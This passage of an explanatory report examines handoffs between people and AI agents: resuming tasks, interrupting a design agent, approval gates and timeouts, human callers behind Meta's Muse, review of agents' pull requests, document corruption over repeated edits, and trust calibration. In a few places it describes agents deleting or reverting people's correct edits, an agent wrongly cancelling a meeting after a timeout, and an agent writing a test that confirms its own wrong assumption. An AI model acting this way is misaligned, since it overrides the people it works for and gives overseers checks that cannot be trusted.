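If the two failed fixes took 25 minutes each, a new session with no record of them may spend 50 minutes repeating them. That leaves nine minutes for the third fix, so the session after it could easily run out of time at the same point.

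An agent can also undo correct work when the goal isn't written down. Suppose the developer edits the branch so that the export keeps the apostrophe, but leaves no explanation. In the next session, the agent has only the requirement that the export mustn't be empty. Removing the apostrophe meets that requirement with less code, so the agent deletes her edit, and she has to notice and restore it.

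Agents don't reliably record these things on their own. In Hunt and colleagues' simulated database move, agents nearly always failed to resume from a note until the instructions listed what the note had to contain. Agents can also overlook information they receive. *Collaborative Gym* (2024) describes a test environment where agents and simulated people share tools, messages and documents. Ignored messages contributed to 46% of the failures there, and repeated or omitted actions to 33%. Mixed teams finished fewer tasks within 30 steps than agents working alone, but the best collaborative agent produced better results on the tasks it finished.

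### Stepping in while the agent is working

When a person takes over part of a task that an agent is still working on, the work doesn't pause for her to write a note, so the agent has to work out what she changed and why. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, studied this with professional designers in Figma, a program for designing web pages and apps. The designers spoke to an agent and watched it build a page step by step on a canvas they could also edit.

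In the first study, ten designers found it useful to watch the agent. They could see that it had misunderstood them before it finished, or collect pictures for the next part of the page while it worked. Many also wanted to edit its unfinished work, because showing it what they meant seemed easier than explaining. But the agent tracked only how the canvas as a whole had changed and couldn't tell its own changes from a designer's, so it sometimes misread or reverted their edits. Designers who saw this happen stopped editing while the agent was running. Others held back from the start, because they had learned from other tools that interrupting an agent could derail it.

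Son and colleagues then built a second agent, CLEO, which keeps separate records of what it and the person have done. After each step, it checks whether the person's changes conflict with its plan or suggest a new direction. If they do, it revises the plan. Otherwise, it continues and leaves the person's work alone.

Twelve designers used CLEO for two tasks, and the next day they watched recordings of themselves and explained what they had done. The sessions contained 255 turns, each of which began with a request and ended when the agent stopped. In 69% of turns, the designers ignored the agent for at least part of the time, and in 70% they watched it. They worked at the same time as the agent in 34%, gave it further instructions in 27% and stopped it early in 7%. One turn could include several of these behaviors.

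While the agent was working, some designers edited the element it was editing, or changed one element to show it how to treat the others. Some copied part of its output, or duplicated a whole unfinished design and developed the copy themselves. Others completed a step that the agent had planned but not yet reached. If the agent doesn't remove that step from its plan, it will do the work again.

Six kinds of event led designers to step in:

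| Trigger | Share of turns | What the designer did |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's unfinished work gave her an idea | 4.3% | Worked alongside it |
| She wanted a result sooner | 14.5% | Worked alongside it |
| The design was ready for fine detail | 9.8% | Worked alongside it |
| The agent had misunderstood the task | 10.6% | Worked alongside it, instructed it or stopped it |
| The quality of its work dropped too low | 15.3% | Worked alongside it, instructed it or stopped it |
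| She thought of a new task for it | 15.3% | Instructed it or stopped it |

The only problems with the agent's work were misunderstandings and poor quality, which occurred in at most 26% of turns. A more capable agent would probably cause fewer interruptions for these reasons, but designers would still have other reasons to step in.

What a designer did next depended on what Son and colleagues call enabling factors. The factors are whether she knew what the agent could do, how important her own work was at that moment, whether she found it easier to show a change or describe it, and how she expected the agent to respond. Son and colleagues combined the triggers and factors into a decision model, which works roughly as follows:

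1. If the designer doesn't know how well the agent handles this kind of task, she watches. She may let it finish even when something goes wrong, because she wants to see what it can do.
2. If she does know, and her own work is much more important, she leaves the agent alone. Otherwise she watches.
3. When a trigger occurs, she edits the work if showing is easier and she has nothing else to do. If she is busy with something else and expects the agent to understand, she tells it what to change. If she thinks it can't do the task at all, she stops it.
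4. She may also do nothing, because correcting the agent would take too much effort.

The designer revisits these choices as the work continues. Someone who has left the agent alone may start watching it once her own work becomes less pressing.

Samples of this size are better for finding what people do than for measuring how often they do it. If one designer in five would behave in a certain way, there is a 93% chance that at least one of 12 will. If only one in 20 would, the chance is 46%. The 33.73% figure is much less certain than its two decimal places suggest. If the 255 turns were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 28% to 40%. But turns by the same designer are likely to be similar. With a correlation of 0.2 between them, the 255 turns would contain about as much information as 50 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 21% to 47%.

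Everyone in the second study used CLEO, so the study can't show how much the separate records increased people's willingness to step in. Son and colleagues revised the decision model until it accounted for the 255 turns, and they haven't tested it on new ones. A developer can't watch Copilot's branch as easily as a designer watches a canvas, so she may notice fewer opportunities to help.

### When extra collaborators make a team worse

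Adding people to an unfinished task gives a team more knowledge, but also more handoffs in which that knowledge can get lost. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) measured this in 1,482 sessions in Collaborative Gym. In each session, an agent had to answer a question about archaeological data, such as when copper use first peaked, to the nearest century. The agent worked alone, with a simulated data analyst, with a simulated researcher, or with both. The agent and the simulated people all used the same language model, DeepSeek V3.2.

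The agent scored 0.71 out of 1 on its own and 0.63 with both collaborators. The larger teams sent more messages and did more work than the agent alone, but produced worse answers. Kotalwar and colleagues see this as process loss, a term from Steiner's 1972 work on groups. In one session on the copper question, the analyst asked for broader evidence, but the agent never acted on the request. It placed the peak in the 9th century BCE, and the correct answer was the 35th.

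Kotalwar and colleagues tested two kinds of support, shared memory and approval gates. Teams with shared memory recorded, before starting the task, who knew what, who was responsible for which part, and what evidence the answer needed. With approval gates, certain actions took effect only after a particular collaborator approved them. Teams with both used the shared memory to decide which actions needed approval and from whom. For teams with only the gates, the researchers chose the approvers.

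| Team | No support | Shared memory | Approval gates | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and analyst | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Agent and researcher | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Agent, analyst and researcher | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The standard errors are between 0.05 and 0.07, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The largest difference is the three-member team's rise from 0.63 to 0.76 with both supports, and neither support alone produced as large a rise. A plausible reason is that recording who understands the dates doesn't require the agent to consult that person, and a gate helps only if that person is the approver.

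The supported team's advantage over the agent working alone is much less clear, at only 0.05 (0.76 versus 0.71). On another measure, how well the evidence from the session backed the final answer, the agent alone scored 0.28, the three-member team 0.19, and the same team with both supports 0.23. The supports may therefore have mostly offset the harm from adding collaborators.

They also tripled the number of messages in the three-member team, from about 6 to 18 per session. Reading these is no burden for simulated people, but it would be for a developer with ten agents. The simulation also made coordination harder than it might be in a real team. The agent could see everyone's actions, but each simulated person could see only their own, and nobody could update the shared memory after the task started. A tracker that shows everyone the current state might prevent some of the process loss with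 fewer messages.

### When the person doesn't answer

An approval gate can hold up a task indefinitely if the approver has gone home. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes this problem in Electric Elves, a system that gave each member of a research group a software agent called Friday. One of Friday's jobs was to tell colleagues whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The user usually knew best but didn't always reply.

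At first, Friday waited indefinitely for a person to decide, while the other participants sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided for itself. One Friday agent reached the limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting. Another agent delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

Scerri and colleagues concluded that an agent should plan a sequence of steps in advance, called a transfer-of-control strategy. They write H when a person has control, A when the agent does, and D when the agent buys time, for example by postponing a meeting. H(5)A means the person has five minutes to decide before control passes to the agent.

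To compare strategies, let $P(t)$ be the probability density of a reply at time $t$, $W(t)$ the cost of having waited until then, and $Q_H$ and $Q_A$ the expected value of the person's decision and the agent's. If the agent takes over at time $T$, the expected value is

$$\int_0^T P(t)\,\big[Q_H - W(t)\big]\,dt + \big[Q_A - W(T)\big]\int_T^\infty P(t)\,dt$$

The first part covers replies that arrive in time, and the second covers the cases where the agent has to decide.

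Suppose that at four o'clock, Copilot asks the developer whether to keep the apostrophe, and the next version of the program is due out at five. She takes half an hour to reply on average, and is equally likely to reply at any moment however long she has been silent. Her answer is always right. A guess by the agent has an expected loss of 2. Each hour of delay costs 2 before the release is due and 10 afterwards, because the whole team is then waiting. Postponing the release by an hour costs 0.5. Leaving out the value of her time, the expected losses are:

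| Strategy | What the agent does | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | Guesses immediately | 2.00 |
| H | Waits for as long as it takes | 1.54 |
| H(60)A | Waits until five, then guesses | 1.14 |
| H(60)DH(60)A | Waits until five, postpones the release once, waits until six, then guesses | 1.09 |

Before five, the agent has no reason to give up. However long it has waited, the expected further wait is still half an hour, which costs 1, while a guess costs 2. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that an agent should keep waiting if handing over control was right in the first place, costs rise steadily and silence doesn't make a reply less likely. At five, the expected cost of waiting jumps to 5, so the agent should postpone the release or guess.

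Postponing is worthwhile if it costs less than about 0.86. If a second postponement would cost 1 because it annoys people more, the agent should guess at six instead. The Friday agent that delayed one meeting almost 50 times did not account for the growing nuisance to the other participants.

Silence often makes a reply less likely. If there was a 20% chance at four o'clock that the developer had already left for the day, an hour without an answer raises it to about 65%. Postponing the release would then be worse on average than guessing, even if the postponement itself did no harm.

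The right time limit also depends on how the agent contacts the person. Users of Electric Elves took five minutes on average to reply at their workstations, but an hour on a handheld device. If a reply is equally likely at any moment, about 63% of workstation replies arrive within five minutes, compared with only 8% of handheld replies. Scerri and colleagues therefore had each Friday agent recalculate its best next step as the user moved around and the meeting approached. The system ran for more than six months and made thousands of these decisions. Users could also forbid particular actions, such as cancelling an important meeting.

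A strategy can end with the agent only if the agent has the authority to decide. Copilot, for example, can't merge its own fix just because nobody reviewed it in time. When the agent lacks that authority, control has to pass to a second person, which the model allows. The handover note should name that person in advance.

### Handing phone calls to human callers

In an issue tracker, the person who takes over usually belongs to the same team, but a personal assistant may pass a task to a stranger. In September 2026, Meta tested this kind of handoff with Muse, an AI agent that can phone businesses to book haircuts, check stock or ask for quotes. Meta told employees that Muse could hand a request to a trained human caller, who would make the call and complete the request. It turned the feature on for half of them, according to The Business Times' *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new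 personal AI agent, Muse*.

People made some of Muse's calls, partly because some businesses refused to talk to an AI. When an employee had Muse phone his insurance company, the company kept hanging up. Shivam, in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, says human callers handled calls that Muse couldn't complete. But Koebler (2026), in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, reports that it isn't clear how often or when a call went to a person, so some may have gone to one from the start.

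A Meta vice-president wrote that in some tests, human callers could raise the success rate to between 95% and 98%, compared with a "lower percentage" for AI calls. She gave no figure for the AI, so the size of the improvement is unknown. A 95% success rate would also be more impressive if people mostly took over calls that had already failed than if they handled the easy ones too.

Employees worried mainly about what the callers would learn. "We are one bug away from unnecessary information being leaked to human callers," one wrote. According to Koebler, a tester found out only after the call that a person had made it, and was concerned about information shared in the belief that only an AI would use it. When Meta replied that the callers had been trained extensively to keep data safe, an employee objected that training "is not a [security] mechanism." Another employee read in a transcript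 that the person negotiating his cable bill had made a racist reference.

The vice-president admitted that starting without proper disclosures "was a miss" and said Meta had withdrawn the feature for now. A spokesperson called employees' response "overwhelmingly positive" and said Meta would release the feature only with proper disclosures. Meta later made Muse's phone calls available to paying subscribers, according to Engadget's *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf*.

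A handover to a stranger has to include the details the task requires and leave out the rest. Someone booking a haircut needs a name, a choice of times and perhaps a price limit, but not the conversation in which the user mentioned a job interview. The cable bill is harder because the caller may need the account number and the user's identity to get through, and has to know which offers the user would accept. Software could send only these details and ask the user to approve them first, but this brings back some of the effort the user wanted to avoid.

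Meta had tried something similar a decade earlier with M, an assistant in Facebook Messenger. Media reports later estimated that people did about 70% of its tasks. Google's Duplex, which phoned restaurants and other businesses, was designed to recognise when it couldn't complete a call and alert a human operator. According to reports that Shivam cites, Google said in 2019 that people started about a quarter of Duplex's calls and had to intervene in 15% of the calls the AI started. People therefore took part in about 36% of all the calls.

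Several newer assistants also depend on people. According to Vesti.bg's summary of a CNBC report, Dazzle's AI was helping a customer with home repairs when it confused two kinds of glass and considered whether a table top would fit a broken window. A human worker noticed the mistake and took over. Wajo uses people for phone calls and for CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to block bots.

Duckbill divides tasks into smaller ones that its workers can do reliably. This could also protect privacy, since a worker who only phones a clinic doesn't need to see the rest of the request. But each division adds another handover where information can be lost. Dazzle and Duckbill say they vet their workers, and Dazzle's head, Marissa Mayer, says she looks for discreet people. The Meta employee's objection about training applies here too, because vetting doesn't limit what a worker can see.

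An agent can also return a task to the user, as OpenAI's browser agent Operator could when it got stuck. This avoids showing the user's details to a stranger, but the user has to finish the work and needs to know what the agent has already done. Mint's *AI in your WhatsApp* describes an AI consultant in Bengaluru who asked an assistant called Faff to book a courier. He ended up with bookings on three platforms, a delayed refund and a delivery driver who begged him to stop the AI from calling every minute.

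## How people review what agents deliver

In review, an agent hands its finished work back to a person. The developer who reviews Copilot's apostrophe fix didn't see the agent choose its approach, so she has to judge the fix from the changed code, the description and the test results.

This handoff is best documented in software repositories, because they record each pull request, the comments on it, any later changes and whether it was merged.

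### 567 pull requests made with Claude Code

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects between late February and the end of April 2025. It compares them with 567 pull requests that the same developers made in the same projects without the agent, some as early as April 2024.

Projects merged 83.8% of the agent's pull requests and 91.0% of the others. Among merged pull requests, 54.9% of the agent's and 58.5% of the others needed no further commits, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Counting further commits misses anything the developer corrected before opening the pull request.

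People or agents revised the other 214 merged pull requests from Claude Code. The revisions fixed bugs in 47.7% of them, updated documentation in 29.0%, restructured code in 27.1% and corrected style in 23.4%. Some of the bugs came from code that kept running after a serious error, for example by treating a failed file operation as a warning. Claude helped revise 41.1% of the 214 pull requests, so reviewers often didn't have to make the changes by hand.

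Reviewers also had more to read in the agent's pull requests. The median description was 355 words long, compared with 56 for the other pull requests, and 39.9% of the agent's pull requests combined several purposes, compared with 12.2% of the others.

Watanabe and colleagues conclude that most rejections had more to do with the project's circumstances than with faults in the code. For example, developers had chosen another solution in 12.0% of the 92 rejected pull requests, and another 5.4% existed only to trigger automatic checks. But projects closed 64.1% without explanation, so the main reason for rejection is unknown.

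### Acceptance by agent and task

*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) compared five agents on 33,596 pull requests to popular GitHub projects, using data up to 1 August 2025. For every agent, projects accepted documentation changes more often than bug fixes or new features.

In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) collected 9,428 pull requests by the same five agents from 489 Python projects, up to 20 November 2025. Because some projects accept far more than others, they also used the projects with at least two such pull requests to estimate how often each agent's work would be merged in a typical project.

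The first three columns below show acceptance rates from the first study. The last two show the share merged in the Python projects, before and after adjusting for differences between projects.

| Agent | Documentation | Bug fixes | New features | Python projects, unadjusted | Python projects, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 92% | 82% | 81% | 91% | 74% |
| Claude Code | 75% | 57% | 57% | 79% | 84% |
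| Cursor | 74% | 68% | 60% | 55% | 64% |
| Copilot | 61% | 42% | 38% | 70% | 60% |
| Devin | 71% | 43% | 54% | 38% | 43% |

Codex has the highest unadjusted rates throughout, but Claude Code ranks above it after the adjustment. Much of Codex's work apparently went to projects that merge most of the pull requests they receive. The adjusted gap could be due to chance, partly because only 191 of these pull requests came from Claude Code.

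The adjusted rates still don't rank the agents by code quality. The model doesn't account for the type of task or the developer who gave the instructions. Agents and developers may also differ in when they open a pull request. If a developer inspects each change first and opens a pull request only for the good ones, the failures aren't counted.

Acceptance doesn't rise with the quality of the explanation either. Rahman and colleagues used a classifier to check whether each commit message explained both what had changed and why. Averaged across task types, 68% of Claude's messages did, compared with 32% of Codex's.

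### Work that merges with little review

A pull request can merge without anybody having examined it closely. Rahman and colleagues found no recorded review comments on 90.6% of the pull requests in their data, and on 98.2% of those by Codex. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports no recorded review activity of any kind on 61.38% of a same-sized set from the same collection. Many reviews therefore probably consisted of a decision without comments. Agents wrote 71.58% of the review comments. A maintainer can read code without leaving a trace, so a missing record doesn't prove that nobody looked.

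Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, added to this collection 174,567 pull requests that people had made in the same projects without an agent. They grouped pull request authors by how much of the project's existing code each had written. In the table, "no outside feedback" means that a pull request merged without a comment or review from anyone except its author or a bot.

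| Author's share of existing code | Merged, without AI | Merged, with AI | No outside feedback, without AI | No outside feedback, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half of code owners | 89.7% | 73.2% | 15% | 61% |
| Lower half of code owners | 86.0% | 73.3% | 23% | 58% |
| None | 78.4% | 84.8% | 23% | 87% |

People who had written none of the existing code had the lowest merge rate among those working without AI but the highest among those working with it. With AI, their work also received the least feedback and merged after an average of about four hours, compared with almost four days for people in this group who worked without AI.

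Gao and colleagues suggest that these people may have used AI mainly for easy tasks. The way the study measured ownership could also contribute, because it did so only once, just before each project's first pull request with AI. Someone who became a leading developer afterwards would still count as having written nothing, but might be able to merge their own work without waiting for anyone.

Pull requests from an agent's own account merged only 55.3% of the time, and nearly all of those that merged had received feedback from a person. But a developer who starts an agent and comments on its pull request counts as an outside reviewer, while her checking isn't counted if she submits the same work from her own account. Some of the difference in feedback may therefore come from whose account opened the pull request.

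Light review may also depend more on the contributor than on the use of AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People typically reviewed a smaller share of pull requests with traces of AI than of those without (the median gap was 8.1 percentage points). The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for it. The number of review comments per thousand lines also fell over the study period for all types of pull request.

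### Bugs that appear after merging

Later bugs measure quality more directly than acceptance does. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared merged pull requests, 2,275 by agents and 2,275 by people, and traced bugs back to the changes that introduced them. The agents' pull requests were about as likely as the people's to have introduced a bug, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

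This is better evidence for agents' work than a high merge rate, but it covers only work that projects had accepted. It also leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet. The agents mostly did repetitive, well-structured tasks, so if people's tasks were harder, an equal bug rate wouldn't mean that the agents could have done those tasks equally well.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, more than double the 21.2 of early 2025.

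AI use probably explains only part of this increase. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month, and estimate that AI use raised a developer's output by a factor of 1.46. Developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily, so this figure may also partly reflect other changes. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but nobody measured how useful the extra code was.

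The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Applying the reported shares to the growth in volume gives approximate numbers for every 100 pull requests the company had before:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
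|---|---|---|
| A person wrote comments | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People reviewed more pull requests than before, but the number that received no human review rose about ninefold. AI reviewers covered much of the difference, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. Late in the period, the company also began approving some pull requests automatically.

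This kept the work moving but did not make careful review faster. Among merged pull requests with written comments from a person, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours in 2026, up from about 63 before the surge.

He and colleagues describe the rates of merges and reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) as stable, although the merge rate fell from 91% to 85%. Neither rate is a good measure of quality here. Some pull requests became easier to merge because they no longer needed a person's approval. Reverts per developer grew 1.4 times while pull requests grew 1.8 times, so the share of reverts fell even though their number rose.

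Pull requests that fixed bugs grew 2.6 times per developer, faster than pull requests overall. The data can't show whether they fixed old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced. After merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than expected from their generally higher activity. The study is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it couldn't measure outages, undiscovered bugs or whether code was getting harder to maintain.

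He and colleagues call the gain an "upper envelope", roughly the most a typical company should expect, because conditions were unusually favourable. The company was young and enthusiastic about AI, didn't limit spending on AI tools, and had many new repositories. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, where the gain could have been due to chance. The upper envelope is a judgement based on these conditions, and better tools could still produce larger gains elsewhere.

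### Damage that builds up over many edits

In a pull request, the reviewer can see which lines the agent changed. Many other documents come back as complete new files, and damage from one edit can carry over into the next. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) at Microsoft Research measured this damage in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, using DELEGATE-52, a test with real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

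Each edit in the test has a matching edit that reverses it. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. If it does both steps correctly, the ledger is the same as before. The score after $k$ edits is

$$RS@k = \text{sim}(s, \hat{s}_{k/2})$$

where $s$ is the original document, $\hat{s}_{k/2}$ is the document after $k/2$ round trips, and sim measures how much of the content is still correct. The measure is specific to each field. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it.

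Laban and colleagues tested 19 models over 20 edits and found that they lost 50% of the content on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro preserved 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 73.1% and GPT-5.4 71.5%, an average loss of about 25% for these three. The main exception was Python code, which 17 models preserved almost perfectly. Evidence from software may therefore make agents look more reliable than they are in other fields.

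About 80% of the damage came from sudden losses, in which a single round trip lowered the score by at least ten points. Gemini made an error this large in 38% of its runs, so a person who checked a few of the other runs could easily conclude that the model was safe. The strongest models also tended to alter content rather than delete it, which can leave a damaged document looking complete.

Early scores were a poor guide to later ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were nearly equal after two edits, at 91.5% and 91.1%, but after 20 edits GPT-5 had dropped to 48.3% and Kimi K2.5 to 64.1%. Scores fell further on longer documents. GPT-5.4 ended with 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on those of about 10,000.

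In the test, software can find the damage because a correct final document matches the original. An accountant whose ledger has gone through 20 requested changes has no correct copy to compare it with. If she looks only at the final version, she may be unable to tell a wrong amount from an intended change. She could compare each version with the previous one, which would also stop an error from spreading, but she would need 20 reviews instead of one.

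The 25% figure comes from a simulation in which nobody checked or corrected anything along the way. The simulation also reversed every edit, which real users don't do, and errors in either the edit or its reversal counted against the model. Giving four of the models tools for editing files and running code lowered their final scores by about six points on average, but the setup was basic and a better one might help. Newer models may lose less. GPT-5.4 came out 16 months after the version of GPT-4o that Laban and colleagues tested, which scored only 14.7%.

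### Choosing what to check

He et al. recommend deciding in advance which pull requests can skip human review, but leave open how best to divide reviewers' attention. The main options are to check everything, check a random sample, concentrate on risky work, or rely on automatic tests.

Suppose agents deliver 200 fixes a week. Of these, 180 are ordinary, and 5% of them contain a fault. The other 20 affect payments or customer data, and 10% of them contain a fault. That makes nine ordinary faults and two serious ones. If an ordinary fault does 1 unit of harm and a serious one does 20, the total harm is 49 units.

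To illustrate the trade-offs, suppose also that a careful 15-minute review finds 80% of faults, a 3-minute review finds 30%, and automatic tests find 50%.

| Policy | Reviewer's hours | Faults found (of 11) | Harm prevented (of 49) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything carefully | 50 | 8.8 | 39.2 |
| Review everything quickly | 10 | 3.3 | 14.7 |
| Carefully review 40 at random | 10 | 1.8 | 7.8 |
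| Carefully review the 20 risky fixes and 20 others | 10 | 2.4 | 32.8 |
| Run automatic tests on everything | 0 | 5.5 | 24.5 |
| Run tests, then review the 20 risky fixes and 20 others | 10 | 6.7 | 40.9 |

Reviewing everything carefully finds the most faults, but takes more than a full working week. If the reviewer has only ten hours, she either leaves some fixes unchecked or hurries through them all. A rule that a person must approve everything can therefore lead to every fix being recorded as approved with little checking. Even a careful reviewer may miss a requirement she never saw, such as a user's later comment that the export fails only on Windows.

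Random sampling prevents the least harm here, but it shows how often the agents' work is faulty, though only roughly when the sample is small. If a reviewer checks 40 random fixes and finds no faults, the true fault rate could still be about 7%. Sampling is especially likely to miss rare, severe errors like those in DELEGATE-52. If one of ten round trips causes most of the damage, a reviewer who checks two at random has an 80% chance of missing it.

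Checking by risk finds fewer faults than a quick look at everything, but prevents more than twice as much harm. The benefit depends on the reviewer recognising the risky work. If half of the 20 risky fixes look ordinary, a reviewer who checks the ten she recognises and 30 random others prevents about 20 units of harm instead of 33. It is therefore useful to check some of the work labelled ordinary at random, because this can reveal wrong labels.

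A risk label can reflect both how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. Results from Laban and colleagues suggest giving more attention to long documents, long series of edits, and tasks that rearrange a whole document, such as splitting or merging files. Models handled local changes to text better.

Automatic tests can check every delivery without using a reviewer's time, but they only find faults somebody thought to test for. If an agent wrongly assumes that an export should drop apostrophes, it can write a test that checks they are gone, and the test will pass. Style rules are easier to check automatically, and checking them before review would have spared people some of the corrections that Watanabe and colleagues found.

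An AI reviewer can look for problems that no test specifies, but it can also miss many. Laban and colleagues found that general similarity measures, including GPT-5.4 as a judge, captured at most 25% of the variation in their field-specific scores. A team that regularly edits ledgers could instead write a check for them, such as one that confirms the total and the number of entries stay the same when the agent only rearranges entries. This check would still miss two swapped amounts.

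In the example, combining tests with risk-based checks prevents slightly more harm than carefully reviewing everything, in a fifth of the time. This assumes that the reviewer finds 80% of the faults that the tests missed, which is probably optimistic because tests tend to catch the obvious ones. If she finds only half of the missed faults, the combination prevents about 35 units of harm, still more than any other policy in the table that takes ten hours or less.

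## Trust calibration and over-reliance

A reviewer may approve Copilot's fixes without reading them because she thinks the agent is excellent, or because she has serious doubts about it but must get through forty more fixes before five o'clock. Better information about the agent's mistakes could change her behaviour if she overrates it, but not if she is short of time.

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is a person's attitude that an agent will help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Reliance is her actual use of the agent. Trust makes reliance more likely, but reliance also depends on her workload, her self-confidence and the effort of using the system. In one of their examples of over-reliance, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty didn't intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned,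 and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts an agent and how reliable it is on the task at hand. Trust that matches the agent's average reliability can still be wrong for individual tasks. In the pool of 100 tasks, a developer who bases her trust on the agent's overall accuracy of 77% for every task trusts it too little on precise bug reports and far too much on vague complaints. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, because it doesn't distinguish between the agent's functions. They also describe low resolution, where large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust.

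Asking people how much they trust an agent is a poor substitute for watching what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so reported reliance explained about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with the advice. People who used the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance. Reading the evidence may have made them doubtful, or doubtful people may have been more likely to read it.

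### Two rates of appropriate reliance

Counting how often a reviewer accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones can mislead, because she may have reached the same answer without the agent. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people answer first, then show them the AI's advice and let them answer again. They count only the cases where exactly one of the two was right at first, and calculate two rates:

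$$r_{AI} = \frac{\text{cases where she switches to the AI's right answer}}{\text{cases where she was wrong and the AI was right}}$$

$$r_{self} = \frac{\text{cases where she keeps her own right answer}}{\text{cases where she was right and the AI was wrong}}$$

Schemmer and colleagues call these relative AI reliance ($r_{AI}$) and relative self-reliance ($r_{self}$). A low $r_{AI}$ means under-reliance on the AI, and a low $r_{self}$ means over-reliance. A person can have both problems at once.

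Suppose a person and an agent work on the same 100 tasks. The person's $r_{AI}$ is 70% and her $r_{self}$ is 40%.

| Who was right at first | Tasks | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 |
| Only the agent | 20 | 14 |
| Only the person | 10 | 4 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 78 |

The person alone gets 70 right, so the agent has helped her. But the agent alone gets 80 right, and a reviewer who always chose correctly between the two answers would get 90. In general, the team gets

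$$60 + 20\,r_{AI} + 10\,r_{self}$$

tasks right. With an $r_{AI}$ of 70%, it beats the agent only if $r_{self}$ is above 60%. With an $r_{self}$ of 40%, it beats the agent only if $r_{AI}$ is above 80%.

The two rates also measure how well she tells good advice from bad. If she ignored the content and followed the agent in a random 70% of disagreements, $r_{AI}$ would be 70%, $r_{self}$ would be 30%, and she would get 77 answers right in total. Her judgement about when to follow the agent therefore added one right answer. If the two rates add up to 100%, she does no better than someone who decides at random.

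Schemmer and colleagues measured the rates in an experiment with 199 people, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict. The others also saw an explanation, with the words that had influenced the verdict marked in colour.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice ($r_{AI}$) | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Kept their own right answer ($r_{self}$) | 71.9% | 69.5% |
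| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

Explanations increased the use of correct advice, though the increase was only just significant (p = 0.05), and self-reliance did not change significantly. Reported trust hardly differed between the groups, so reliance seems to have changed without a change in trust.

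Without explanations, people switched to the AI's answer about as often when it was right (29.6% of cases) as when it was wrong (28.1%), so they mostly kept their own answers regardless. This makes it doubtful that they could recognise wrong advice, which is how Schemmer and colleagues interpreted the 71.9% of cases where people did not switch to a wrong answer. With explanations, the switching rates were 38.9% when the AI was right and 30.6% when it was wrong, a modest improvement in judgement. The human-AI team was still not significantly more accurate than people alone.

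The advice was also unusually bad, because the researchers chose reviews so that the classifier, which was 86% accurate overall, was wrong on half of them. If it had been right 86% of the time, and people had made independent mistakes and kept the same two rates, they would have reached about 64% accuracy without explanations and 68% with them. Accepting every verdict would have given 86%, so under-reliance would have been by far the larger problem.

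Both rates require an initial answer from the person, which a reviewer in an issue tracker seldom gives. They also leave out cases where the person and agent both start with wrong answers but find the right one together, as the trivia teams sometimes did. Researchers also disagree on terms. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), switching from a wrong answer to correct advice counts as "appropriate reliance" in one scheme and as "beneficial over-reliance" in another. The review finds little research on whether such measures are valid across fields.

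### Why a better agent can let more errors through

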